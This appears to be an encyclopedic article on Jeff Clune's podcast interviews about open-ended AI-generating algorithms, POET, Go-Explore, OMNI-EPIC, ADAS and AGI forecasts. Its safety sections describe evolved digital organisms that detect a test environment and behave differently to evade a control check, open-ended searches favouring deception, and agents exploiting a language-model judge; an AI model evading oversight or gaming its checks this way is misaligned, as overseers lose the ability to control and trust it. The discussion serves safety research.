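# Jeff Clune's podcast interviews on open-endedness, AGI and AI risk

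## Who Jeff Clune is and what he argued by 2020

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He studies open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs. Human culture and biological evolution both have this property. Clune told Gormely (2022), in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune’s quest to create open-ended AI systems*, that evolution "has been innovating endlessly for 3.5 billion years". He wants to write algorithms that do the same. Since 2019 he has argued that such algorithms may reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, before researchers build it by hand. Over the same period he has said that this route is more dangerous than building AGI by hand.

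Clune's CV lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Michigan (1999), a master's in philosophy from Michigan State University (2005) and a doctorate in computer science, also from Michigan State (2010). At Michigan State he worked on digital evolution, in which computer programs copy themselves with random changes and the better ones leave more copies. After a fellowship at Cornell, he taught at the University of Wyoming from 2013 to 2019. He also helped lead the start-up Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and became a founding member of Uber AI Labs, the research group that grew out of it. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI hired most of his old Uber team a few months after he arrived, as Heaven reported in *Getting AI to create itself* (2021). He joined UBC in 2021, advised Google's laboratory DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and co-founded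 the company Recursive in January 2026.

### The interviews

Clune has explained this work in several long podcast interviews. The earliest discussed here is with Software Engineering Daily (2018). In 2022 he appeared on The Gradient Podcast's *Jeff Clune* (2022) and on TWIML (This Week in Machine Learning), in an episode he includes in *Press Coverage*, his list of media appearances. He then spoke to TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and gave the longest of these interviews on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Clune* (2025).

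| Date | Podcast | Host | Length | Subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Software Engineering Daily | Jeff Meyerson | about 56 min | Surprises in digital evolution | Full transcript |
| 1 September 2022 | The Gradient Podcast | Andrey Kurenkov | 1 h 9 min | Genetic algorithms, quality-diversity, curiosity | Show notes |
| December 2022 | TWIML | Sam Charrington | – | AI-generating algorithms | Show notes |
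| March 2023 | TalkRL | Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan | about 1 h | AI-generating algorithms, Minecraft, AGI predictions | Full transcript |
| 4 January 2025 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Tim Scarfe | 2 h | Open-ended algorithms, safety, governance | Show notes, with a transcript in a linked PDF |

Clune speaks in the 2018 episode alongside Joel Lehman and Dusan Misevic, and the transcript marks his answers "JC". Some answers marked as Lehman's are probably Clune's. For example, the long answer on AI safety is marked with Lehman's initials, but Misevic then agrees with "what Jeff said".

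The three had come to discuss *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes published by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. One comes from Clune's work on a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. His team searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touches the ground. They expected to find no gait for the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Searches like this, which collect many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind, are called quality-diversity algorithms, and Clune's later systems build on the idea. On Software Engineering Daily he said that evolution will very often do "exactly what you asked it to do", which is almost never what the researcher wanted.

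### The 2019 paper

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) used "general AI" to mean AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, without defining it further. He called the usual way of pursuing it the manual path. Researchers on this path first discover the parts that intelligence needs, such as a way of processing images or a kind of memory, and most machine-learning papers introduce or improve one such part. Someone must later combine the parts into a working machine. Clune listed more than fifty candidate parts and called the list very partial. The successful combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen. A part that works well with some parts may fail with others, and a fault in a machine with hundreds of interacting parts is hard to trace. He thought combining them might take one very large team years or decades, on the scale of the Apollo program, while academic science rewards small teams for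 publishing a few papers a year.

His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), a system that learns how to produce general AI. He argued for it partly from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program sight directly. Then they hand-designed the features a program should look for, such as edges, and let it learn how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let the program learn the features too, and results improved. Clune expected learned solutions to replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning systems as well.

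The other part was the example of evolution, a very simple algorithm that started from the simplest replicators and produced the human brain. "What's interesting about this approach is that we know it can work," he told Heaven.

Clune named three components, or pillars, that an AI-GA would need. (He later added a fourth, pre-training on human data.)

- **Learned architectures.** An architecture is the layout of a neural network. Search algorithms had already found layouts that beat hand-made ones on standard image-recognition tests.
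- **Learned learning algorithms.** This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In one version, a slow outer process trains a network across many tasks until activity inside the network works as a learning procedure of its own, which can then pick up a new task quickly. Clune compared the outer process to evolution and its product to an animal brain.
- **Generated training environments.** The system invents the tasks and worlds in which its agents learn, and the order in which they meet them. Clune considered this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

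The third pillar has to address a weakness in the analogy with computer vision. A vision program learns from a clear score, the share of pictures it labels correctly, but nobody has such a score for general intelligence. Even a good score would give no guidance at the start. Clune borrowed the example of breeding bacteria for their results on IQ tests, where every candidate scores zero. A score can also mislead. For example, rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came out of radar. Radar was a stepping stone, a discovery that makes a later one possible though nobody sought it for that purpose. Clune therefore preferred an open-ended system that keeps inventing and solving challenges, and he expected general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to some of them.

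The argument is weakest, however, on computing power, because evolution had a planet and billions of years to work with. Clune conceded that the third pillar might need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone had in 2019, and that this shortage favored the manual path. He replied that researchers would not have to repeat evolution in full. They could work out what role environments played in it and reproduce only that, which he predicted would cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude. He also cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that the methods that win in the long run are simple ones that can use ever more computing power. These are predictions, and the example of the brain shows only that the process can work at evolution's scale, which nobody can match, not how much less computation would be enough. Clune thought the AI-GA path more likely than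 the manual path to succeed first, but with "high uncertainty", and he argued that even a 1% to 5% chance would justify more research than it was getting.

### POET, a first attempt at the third pillar

A few months earlier Clune had been a senior author on *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with generated environments. It used a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A few numbers, such as the range of gap widths, describe each obstacle course. The agent, a small neural network, controls the walker's legs, earning points for moving forward and losing 100 if the walker falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

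POET begins with one flat course and one untrained agent. Once an agent scores 200 or more on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change some of the numbers that define it. It then tests a copy of the agent on each new course and discards those where the agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the most unusual of the remaining courses. In the main runs, POET kept 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones.

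Meanwhile every agent trains on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tests many slightly altered copies of the agent and shifts the agent towards the alterations that scored well. If θ stands for the network's weights, each step replaces θ with

θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where each εᵢ is a random alteration, σ sets its size, E is the score on the course, n is the number of copies (512 in these experiments) and α sets the length of the step.

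POET also moves agents between courses. At intervals it tests agents on the other active courses and replaces a course's current agent if one from another course does better. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to move in a kneeling shuffle, which worked well enough there. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but learned over several hundred rounds to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training.

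Wang and colleagues then took hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents on them directly with the same method, making five attempts at each. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged hills and 13.6 on one with high stumps, against the pass mark of 230. The agents walked as far as a difficult obstacle and froze, because going on risked the 100-point penalty and standing still lost no points.

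In a gentler comparison, the team trained new agents on a series of courses that moved step by step towards the target, with as much computation as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but failed for the two harder ones. With the transfers switched off, POET solved no course in the hardest class.

The last comparison is the most informative because it removes only one component of the algorithm. In the other two, the team chose the test courses from those POET had already solved, which biases the result in POET's favor. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target set in advance. Even with a two-dimensional stick figure, each main run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

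POET's world was also too small for it to keep producing new environments for long. Changing the numbers that defined its environments could never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. In the AI-GA paper, Clune proposed searching a space that can express any possible learning environment. He called such a space Darwin Complete, after Turing-complete computers, and admitted that it might be too large to search.

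### What could go wrong

Clune ended the 2019 paper by discussing the dangers. A researcher who sets up the conditions for an AI to emerge has less say over its values than one who builds it piece by piece. If those conditions resemble nature's, with agents competing to survive, they may favor deception and violence, and the researcher may not notice. Clune added that the harshest conditions might also be the quickest way to general AI, or people might believe they were, which would give some organizations a reason to use them.

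He also worried that an AI-GA experiment could take researchers by surprise. It could produce little of interest for years until someone combined the right ingredients with enough computing power and set off a runaway process. The first scientist to succeed might realize it only afterwards. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he considered it far more conceivable on the AI-GA path than on the manual one.

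An anecdote in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows the control problem on a small scale. Charles Ofria, who ran the laboratory where Clune trained, wanted to stop his digital organisms from improving. Whenever one mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they met those inputs. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that copied faster only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. Selection alone produced both ways around the test, without any organism understanding it. Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent.

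Clune defended his decision to publish a paper urging more people to take this dangerous path. He argued that technology does more good than harm on balance, though AI might be an exception; that society is better off knowing the risks; and that somebody will take this path if it is the fastest way to general AI. He called for safety research specific to AI-GAs and wrote that intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish. The inevitability argument is a good reason to warn people, but a weaker reason to move researchers and money onto this path, which was his other aim, since that could bring the danger closer.

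A year later, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, tried to explain more precisely why control is difficult. They separated what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward closely matches the designer's hope. For example, a designer who wants accurate labels rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which pressures might lead to something good. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one result among many. The agents' goals can also drift from what was rewarded, as humans' goals do when they use birth control.

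Ecoffet and colleagues did not see that drift as purely a fault. They argued that love, justice and art matter to people partly because humans came to pursue more than reproduction. Much of the research on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behavior match what people intend, tries to prevent this kind of drift. An agent free to outgrow a crude reward could also depart from what its designers hoped for. Ecoffet and colleagues left open whether such agents would share human values or recognize the moral worth of humans.

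The evidence they gathered from living systems was mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. Cane toads, released in Australia to solve another problem, caused ecological havoc without solving it. The authors compared the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but does not choose the products. They proposed experiments on harmless systems, such as stopping a search partway, restarting it several times from the same point with different random numbers, and measuring how far the results diverge. They offered "few confident recommendations". *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes up the same tension and adds that a constraint that works early on may stop working as the system changes, so designers have to keep revising it.

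## Interviews of 2022 and 2023: language models and a forecast for AGI

Computing power was the weak point of Clune's 2019 argument. In 2022 he proposed starting with data that humans had already produced as a shortcut, and he added this as a fourth pillar to his original three.

Clune's interview with The Gradient Podcast came out in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Lessons from Jeff Clune*, a web page that collects his remarks, dates an AutoML Podcast episode, *The Paths to AGI with Jeff Clune*, to the same month. TWIML's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* came out on 5 December 2022, days after ChatGPT. Its show notes still list three pillars, but they link to the Minecraft experiment that became his main example of a fourth. He publicly proposed the fourth pillar later that month in an online debate about AGI, and explained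 it at length on TalkRL in March 2023.

### Pre-training on human data

A language model such as GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text from the internet, a stage called pre-training. Its developers then train it further for particular jobs, such as answering questions. Clune told TalkRL that the success of pre-training was one of the major lessons of the previous eight years of machine learning. He said that AI "sees further by standing on the shoulders of ...".

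Clune regarded the new pillar as optional. An AI-GA could work without human data, as evolution did, but it would probably take a long time. It might also produce an intelligence much less like ours, which he thought could be valuable to anyone studying the range of possible minds. He was willing to postpone that study to get one very intelligent system sooner.

His example was Video PreTraining (VPT), an experiment by his team at OpenAI. It grew out of a conversation with his colleague Bowen Baker. The team wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, which takes a human player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions, such as key presses and mouse movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with random actions and repeats whatever earns a reward. Random actions will practically never produce a diamond pickaxe, so the agent gets no reward to learn from.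 Clune doubted that a computer the size of a planet would solve the task this way.

YouTube holds years of footage of people playing Minecraft, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. A predicted key press therefore can't be checked against the video the way a language model's predicted next word can be checked against the text.

To fill the gap, the team paid people to play while it recorded their actions. Clune put the total at a couple of hundred or a couple of thousand hours. The team then trained a network on the recordings to infer what a player did at a given moment from about two seconds of video on either side. If the character leaves the ground, for example, the player probably pressed the jump button. The task is easy and needs little data because the video shows what happened after the action as well as before it.

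The team then used this network to guess the player's action at every moment in about eight years of YouTube video. The team next trained a separate network, with about half a billion parameters, to predict each action from the earlier video alone. This is imitation learning, and it works much like next-word prediction.

The resulting agent could make crafting tables and wooden tools without further training. Starting from those skills, it learned to make the diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. Clune said the system could "basically do it" but gave no success rate. The project took about a year and a half.

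VPT is good evidence that pre-training works for actions as well as words. It is much weaker evidence for AI-GAs in general, because people chose the game, the task and the design of the network. The method also needs many recordings of people doing something close to what the agent has to learn.

### Why GPT would not be enough

Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, TalkRL's host, asked whether models like ChatGPT were a rival route to AGI. He also asked how one of the largest language models could fit inside an AI-GA's outer loop, which tries out many candidate systems, when a single run of such a model already costs about as much as anyone can afford.

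Clune agreed that nobody could search for a better architecture by training a full GPT for every candidate. He thought the system should work as human researchers do, trying many designs in small networks, looking for principles that explain which ones do well, testing the promising designs at increasing sizes, and launching only a few runs at full scale. The plan saves computing power only if results from small networks carry over to large ones. The system could discard a design whose advantages appear only at full size.

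He also argued that training on human data has a limit. Nobody knows how to cure cancer, so the cure is not in the text that a model learns from. To find one, Clune said, an AI would probably have to become a scientist, choosing experiments and learning from the results. That requires new data, which the third pillar is meant to generate. It may also need better ways of learning. Clune called GPT "an amazing meta-learner", and it was a great surprise that this ability came from training on text. He still expected a system that explores and runs experiments to benefit from more advanced learning methods than human text alone produces. He concluded that an AI-GA that included GPT might succeed decades earlier than one without it.

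Three months earlier, at AI Debate 3, Clune had put more weight on scale. *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate* (Stevenson, 2023) reports that the debate was held online on 23 December 2022 and was devoted to AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, organized it with Vince Boucher of Montreal.AI. In *An epic AI Debate*, Marcus (2022) recommends an account by the journalist Tiernan Ray for the news site ZDNet. The blog post *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022) reprints the passages about Clune.

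In Ray's account, Clune said that AGI could come "within the current paradigm". He pointed out that each version of GPT had fewer flaws than the one before, and that "the same playbook, just scaled up" had removed them. He asked why researchers should now stop and add more structure. The computer scientist Yejin Choi replied that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model, and that its developers had trained it better, with a great deal of human feedback. She also did not accept that ChatGPT was the better system.

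Choi's reply counts against scale as the explanation but fits the fourth pillar well, because human feedback is human data. Clune's remarks at the debate are consistent with what he told TalkRL only if the "current paradigm" includes automated search and experiment as well as larger language models.

### The case against objectives

A system that goes beyond human data needs some way to decide what to try. Clune repeated his 2019 argument against aiming at a fixed goal. He credited the idea to his colleagues Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman and quoted a line from their book, "to achieve your greatest ambitions, you must abandon them." He asked TalkRL's listeners to imagine a king in the age of the abacus who wants a computer and funds only machines that compute more. The king might get an abacus with longer rods, more beads or a third dimension. He would never get a modern computer, because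 that depended on electricity and vacuum tubes, and the people who developed those were not trying to improve computation.

His alternative was quality-diversity search, because some of what it collects will turn out to be stepping stones. The six-legged robot is a small example of the benefit. After it was damaged, it tried very different gaits from a collection Clune's team had built in advance, and found one that worked within six to twelve attempts, in a minute or two. Clune said standard reinforcement learning needs far more trials. He compared the collection to children's play, in which they practice hopping long before an injury makes it useful.

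Chauhan asked how anyone would know that a search without a goal was succeeding. Clune had no measure and said he would know it when he saw it. He would keep a simulation running if its agents began electing leaders, building on one another's inventions or teaching other agents, and would lose interest if it produced white noise or more of the same. When he started his doctorate, he knew of no algorithm worth running for more than a day or so, but by 2023 he thought algorithms could be worth running for months. The ambition is an algorithm that would be interesting to check on after a billion years, wording he credited to the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret.

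No person can watch a search for that long. As part of a solution, Clune suggested that a search could measure variety using models trained on human data. These models already represent many of the ways things can differ, such as walking on two legs or on four. His later systems go further and use a language model to judge what is interesting.

The abacus story is persuasive about goals that nobody yet knows how to reach, but less so about goals whose main steps people can foresee. The Apollo program, for example, had a fixed objective and met it. The story also leaves out that most of the curious things the king might have funded instead would have led to nothing he wanted.

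### Go-Explore

Clune's strongest evidence came from a video game, where a score shows whether the method worked. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things right before earning any points. DeepMind's first well-known deep reinforcement learning system did well on many Atari games but scored zero on this one. Researchers often tackle such games with intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent an extra reward for reaching situations it has not seen before. In 2018, an OpenAI method of this kind reached 11,000 points, which Clune called a huge step up.

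He thought intrinsic motivation had two faults, which he named detachment and derailment. To explain detachment, he described an agent that starts in the middle of a hallway. It goes left, uses up the novelty rewards there and dies. On its next attempt it goes right and does the same. Nothing near the starting point is new anymore, and the agent has no record of the distant places where it could have continued.

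Clune illustrated derailment with a rock climber who gets three quarters of the way up a difficult wall. Training encourages the agent to return to that height, but it also adds random actions along the way to make it explore, and these knock the agent off the wall.

Go-Explore, which Clune developed with Stanley, Lehman, Adrien Ecoffet and Joost Huizinga, deals with both faults by keeping an archive. Whenever the agent reaches an interesting new situation, the algorithm stores it and the route the agent took to it. It then picks a stored situation, returns the agent directly to it and only then lets it explore. Even random actions may get the agent a little higher up the wall, and the algorithm stores the new position too. It also keeps the most efficient route to each situation, so the archive is a quality-diversity collection of routes through the game. Once the archive contains a high-scoring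 route, the team trains a network to play from the beginning and to cope with random disturbances.

Clune recalled a best score of about 18 million on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million at the time.

When Clune presented the work at a 2018 workshop, the DeepMind researcher David Silver questioned its assumptions. The first version returned to a situation by saving and reloading the simulator's state, which a robot in the real world cannot do. The team later built a version in which the agent learns to travel back. This version needs more computation overall, but Clune said it still did far better than all earlier methods. Its exploration was also more efficient, because an agent that has learned to climb three quarters of a wall is good at climbing and no longer has to explore at random. Clune had not yet seen anyone apply the method without a simulator.

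While talking to Chauhan, Clune noticed a similarity to evolution that he said he had not thought of before. A cheetah's genome is like a stored position high on the wall. Small random changes to it may produce something better, whereas a genome assembled entirely at random would not copy itself.

These results support the advice to collect stepping stones, but they do not show that a search can work without any goals. Go-Explore still used the game's score to decide which route to train the final player on, and an open-ended search for general intelligence would have no such score.

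### A 30% chance by 2030

At AI Debate 3, Clune gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. He defined AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work". Marcus replied, "I'll take your bet". Clune's estimate implied a 70% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2030, so a bet at even odds would have favored Marcus.

Chauhan asked in March 2023 whether the estimate still stood. Clune said little had changed in three months and that he would stick with the figure, though he might be slightly "more aggressive now". He then described AGI as AI doing 50% of the work that people were paid for in 2023, and said it would "probably" arrive in 2030.

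The two statements are hard to reconcile, because an event that will probably happen by 2030 has a chance of more than 50%, not 30%. Clune may have meant 2030 as a rough date and put much of the probability in the years just after it. The change of wording makes the mismatch worse, because AI could be capable of half of all paid work for some time before employers used it for that much. The 30% is the only probability he gave, so it is the safer figure to quote.

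An advantage of tying the definition to the work of 2023 is that jobs invented later cannot change the target. But Clune did not say whether "half" refers to hours, wages or tasks, and the answer could shift the date by years. Surveys of AI use at work usually count the people who use AI, which does not measure how much of the work AI does, since someone who consults a chatbot every day may still do nearly all of the job.

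Clune said AI had become so capable that forecasts for AGI depended on how the term was defined. He said AGI would come later if it had to beat humans at everything. He expected AI to meet one definition after another in quick succession.

Alan Turing proposed one of the oldest tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Clune liked the test and wondered why nobody had run it on the latest systems. He thought GPT-4 had "a pretty good chance" of passing and GPT-5 would probably pass.

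Researchers soon ran such tests. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) states its result in its title. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a stricter format, in which each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then judged which was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline, only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

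GPT-4.5 came out before GPT-5, so Clune's guess looks right for short typed conversations. It may also hold beyond English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges questioned a language model in Finnish over 36 games. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, although the researchers had predicted people would do better than chance.

The eleven systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026), including GPT-4o, had more difficulty passing as human in speech. Listeners judged the best of them to be human in 38% of cases in English, compared with 87% for human speakers. Clune had also asked for a test run by "a really smart group of people", and expert judges with more than five minutes might be harder to fool.

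### Safety and responsibility

Clune ended his talk at the debate by warning that "we are not ready" for AGI and that planning had to start now. According to TWIML's show notes, he also discussed the safety issues inherent in AI-generating algorithms and how to address them, but the notes do not describe his proposals.

He told TalkRL that society should think deeply about "whether we should do this", how fast, how to do it safely and what the consequences would be. He did not say whether to go ahead. At the end of the interview, he said everyone in his field should take something like doctors' Hippocratic oath, promising to do good with the technology and not harm. He also asked researchers to be humble about unforeseen effects.

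An oath might deter a researcher who knows that a project is dangerous, but it would do little to prevent the accidental runaway process that Clune had warned of in 2019. It also leaves each researcher to judge what counts as harm, often while working for a company that is racing its competitors.

The press began to ask Clune about the dangers of AI in 2023. His *Press Coverage* page for that year includes The New Yorker's *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* and a Globe and Mail article on why some experts "see doom in AI". In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he commented on Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had left Google in May and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Clune, who gave no numerical estimate of the risk himself, called the warning a "thunderclap" that had alerted scientists, regulators and the public. He said that people rarely change sides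 in this debate and that Hinton was the most influential person in the field.

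## Machine Learning Street Talk, 2025: open-ended systems built on language models

In 2023 Clune could only suggest that models trained on human data might guide a search with no fixed goal. By the time Tim Scarfe interviewed him for Machine Learning Street Talk, he and his collaborators had built several systems that work this way. The show released the two-hour interview as "Agent AI Needs Darwin". A 2:00:14 video on its YouTube channel, "Don't invent faster horses", is almost certainly the same recording. According to the show notes, about 20 minutes are about safety and governance, and most of the rest is about the research.

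### Choosing what is interesting

An open-ended system can choose from infinitely many tasks. One way to narrow them down is to follow learning progress, which means training on tasks where the agent's success rate is changing. This rules out tasks that are far too hard or already mastered, but it leaves many that are pointless. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagined an agent that rearranges silverware forever, where each new arrangement is learnable but not worth learning.

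Adding a formula for novelty doesn't solve the problem, because a measure stops being a good one once it becomes the target (Goodhart's law). A search rewarded for novelty may produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. White noise, for example, is different every time.

Clune had told TalkRL that he would know a successful search when he saw it. OMNI uses a language model to make that judgment. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may have learned to recognize what is interesting, which nobody has managed to express as a formula.

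The algorithm first measures learning progress. It keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly, and takes the difference between them:

|p_recent − p_gradual|

The difference is large when the agent is getting better at a task or forgetting it, and OMNI trains the agent more often on such tasks. The full method also gives extra weight to tasks the agent rarely completes and corrects for successes that random actions would achieve. The language model receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task predicted to be boring by 0.001, so the agent almost never trains on it.

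Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player has to make simple tools before better ones. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones, so only about one task in 75 was interesting. The boring tasks required repeating an action a set number of times, such as collecting five pieces of wood. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, in Crafter and in two other simulated worlds.

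Crafter was an easy test of judgment, however, because collecting five pieces of wood is obviously much like collecting four. According to the show notes, Clune's approach ensures that "interesting" always reflects authentic novelty, but the experiment does not establish this. A language model's judgment is also a measure that a search could learn to exploit. In 2015, Clune and two colleagues helped demonstrate this kind of weakness by producing unrecognizable images that neural networks labeled with high confidence. OMNI is partly protected because its agents earn rewards for completing tasks, not for being judged interesting. The protection would be weaker in a system that also invented the tasks and kept those the language model judged interesting.

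### Writing new worlds as code

OMNI's successor does invent its tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write each new environment as a computer program. Unlike POET's lists of numbers, a program can add a door, a ball or a new rule for scoring. The system repeats the following steps:

1. **Propose a task.** The system picks a task at random from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including some that agents failed to learn. A language model reads these and describes a new task in ordinary English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
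2. **Write the environment.** A language model turns the description into Python code. The code sets up the bridge and the robot, moves the segments, rewards progress across the bridge and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. **Check that the task is new.** A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. The system discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
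4. **Train an agent.** The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It starts from the skills of an earlier agent that mastered a similar task, so it doesn't have to learn everything again.
5. **Test the agent.** A separate piece of code checks whether the agent has done what the description asked.
6. **Store the result.** A mastered task goes into the archive. If the agent fails, a language model revises the environment, perhaps by making it simpler, and the agent tries again. After a set number of attempts, the system stores the task as a failure.

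The reward is separate from the final test because the agent has less opportunity to exploit flaws in a test it never trains on. The two can also measure different things. Rewarding speed and regular leg movements at every moment helps teach a robot to run forward, but the test only has to check whether the robot got far enough.

Because training is slow, Faldor and colleagues showed the system's range in a run of 200 rounds without training agents, assuming instead that they would master every task. The system started from three task descriptions with no moving objects and went on to generate tasks with moving platforms, buttons, levers and deliveries. This shows that a language model can keep generating varied tasks, but not that an agent could learn them.

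Five shorter runs did include training, with a simulated R2D2 robot that could move, turn and jump. In one, agents mastered 16 tasks and failed at 6. They learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also mastered. When an agent couldn't push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't require pushing. The language model uses the record of failures to decide what to change, whereas POET made its changes at random.

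The team also compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that didn't judge interestingness. The full system produced more varied tasks than either. It also scored higher on a count of new tasks that were learnable, eventually solved and interesting, and the count was still rising when the runs ended. Faldor and colleagues called this a "new high watermark" for the field. But a language model also decided which tasks counted as interesting, which gave the full system some advantage because it was built around the same kind of judgment. The comparison of variety is more convincing because it measured how widely the task descriptions and code were spread, rather than relying on a model's judgment.

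The test for success was unreliable too. In a study with 50 participants, human judgments of success matched the code's result only 72.7% of the time. An error matters more here than in an ordinary experiment because later tasks and agents build on whatever the archive records as a success.

### How close this comes to a Darwin Complete space

Python can express any computation, so the space of all Python programs is Darwin Complete in Clune's sense. A system free to write any of them could in principle create anything from a logic puzzle to a virtual world in which agents build computers. But Faldor and colleagues restricted OMNI-EPIC to PyBullet, a physics simulator, so every task has to fit what PyBullet can represent. They proposed letting later versions install other simulators, modify them or write new ones.

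Removing the restriction wouldn't solve the problem of size that Clune raised in 2019, because nearly all possible programs are useless. A language model makes the search more manageable by proposing environments that resemble things people have described. That resemblance may also keep the search close to what people have already thought of. Faldor and colleagues searched online and didn't find the same environments, but they couldn't rule out that some resembled those in the model's training data. They expected the growing archive to push the model beyond human examples but left that for later research.

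OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate specialist for each task. A large collection of specialists is not yet the general intelligence that an AI-generating algorithm is supposed to produce. Faldor and colleagues suggested training one agent on all the environments, but offered no evidence about how well their agents would handle tasks outside their training.

### Copying thoughts and designing agents

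The interview then turned to Thought Cloning, which Clune developed with Shengran Hu at UBC and published in 2023. Clune's earlier Minecraft agent had learned from what players did. Thought Cloning also uses what people say they are thinking as they act, such as a plan to open a door and look for a key behind it. One part of the network learns to produce the next thought from the goal, the scene and earlier thoughts, and another learns to choose an action that fits that thought.

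Hu and Clune tested the idea in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball" and may have to open doors on the way. An agent that copied both thoughts and actions learned faster than one that copied actions alone, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. A program had written the thoughts, though, so they always matched the actions. People who talk while they work leave things out and sometimes explain a decision only after making it, so real recordings would be harder to learn from.

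In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), Hu, Cong Lu and Clune applied the same preference for learned designs over hand-made ones to the software around a language model. An agent here is a program that organizes calls to a model. It might ask for five answers, have the model criticize each one and combine the best parts. Researchers usually design these programs by hand, but in ADAS, as Clune wrote on X in August 2024, "a meta agent invents new agents by programming them in code".

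The meta agent is a language model. It reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, writes a new agent, tests it on a set of problems and adds it to the archive. The best agents it found beat hand-designed ones by about 14 points out of 100 on both reading comprehension and math problems. ADAS is a modern version of Clune's first pillar, learned architectures, except that the search changes how a program uses a neural network rather than the network itself. This takes far less computation than training a new model for every candidate, a requirement that TalkRL's host had raised as an objection in 2023. The underlying model still limits what any of these agents can do.

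### The AI Scientist

Clune applied the idea of an archive to research. In the interview, as quoted in *Lessons from Jeff Clune*, he described a system that would publish each paper "to an internal archive" and "build on its own discoveries forever". A modest finding could then become a stepping stone to a later one, as in human science.

The system he was describing, The AI Scientist, first appeared in 2024. Clune built it with researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of Oxford. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes both the 2024 version and a later one.

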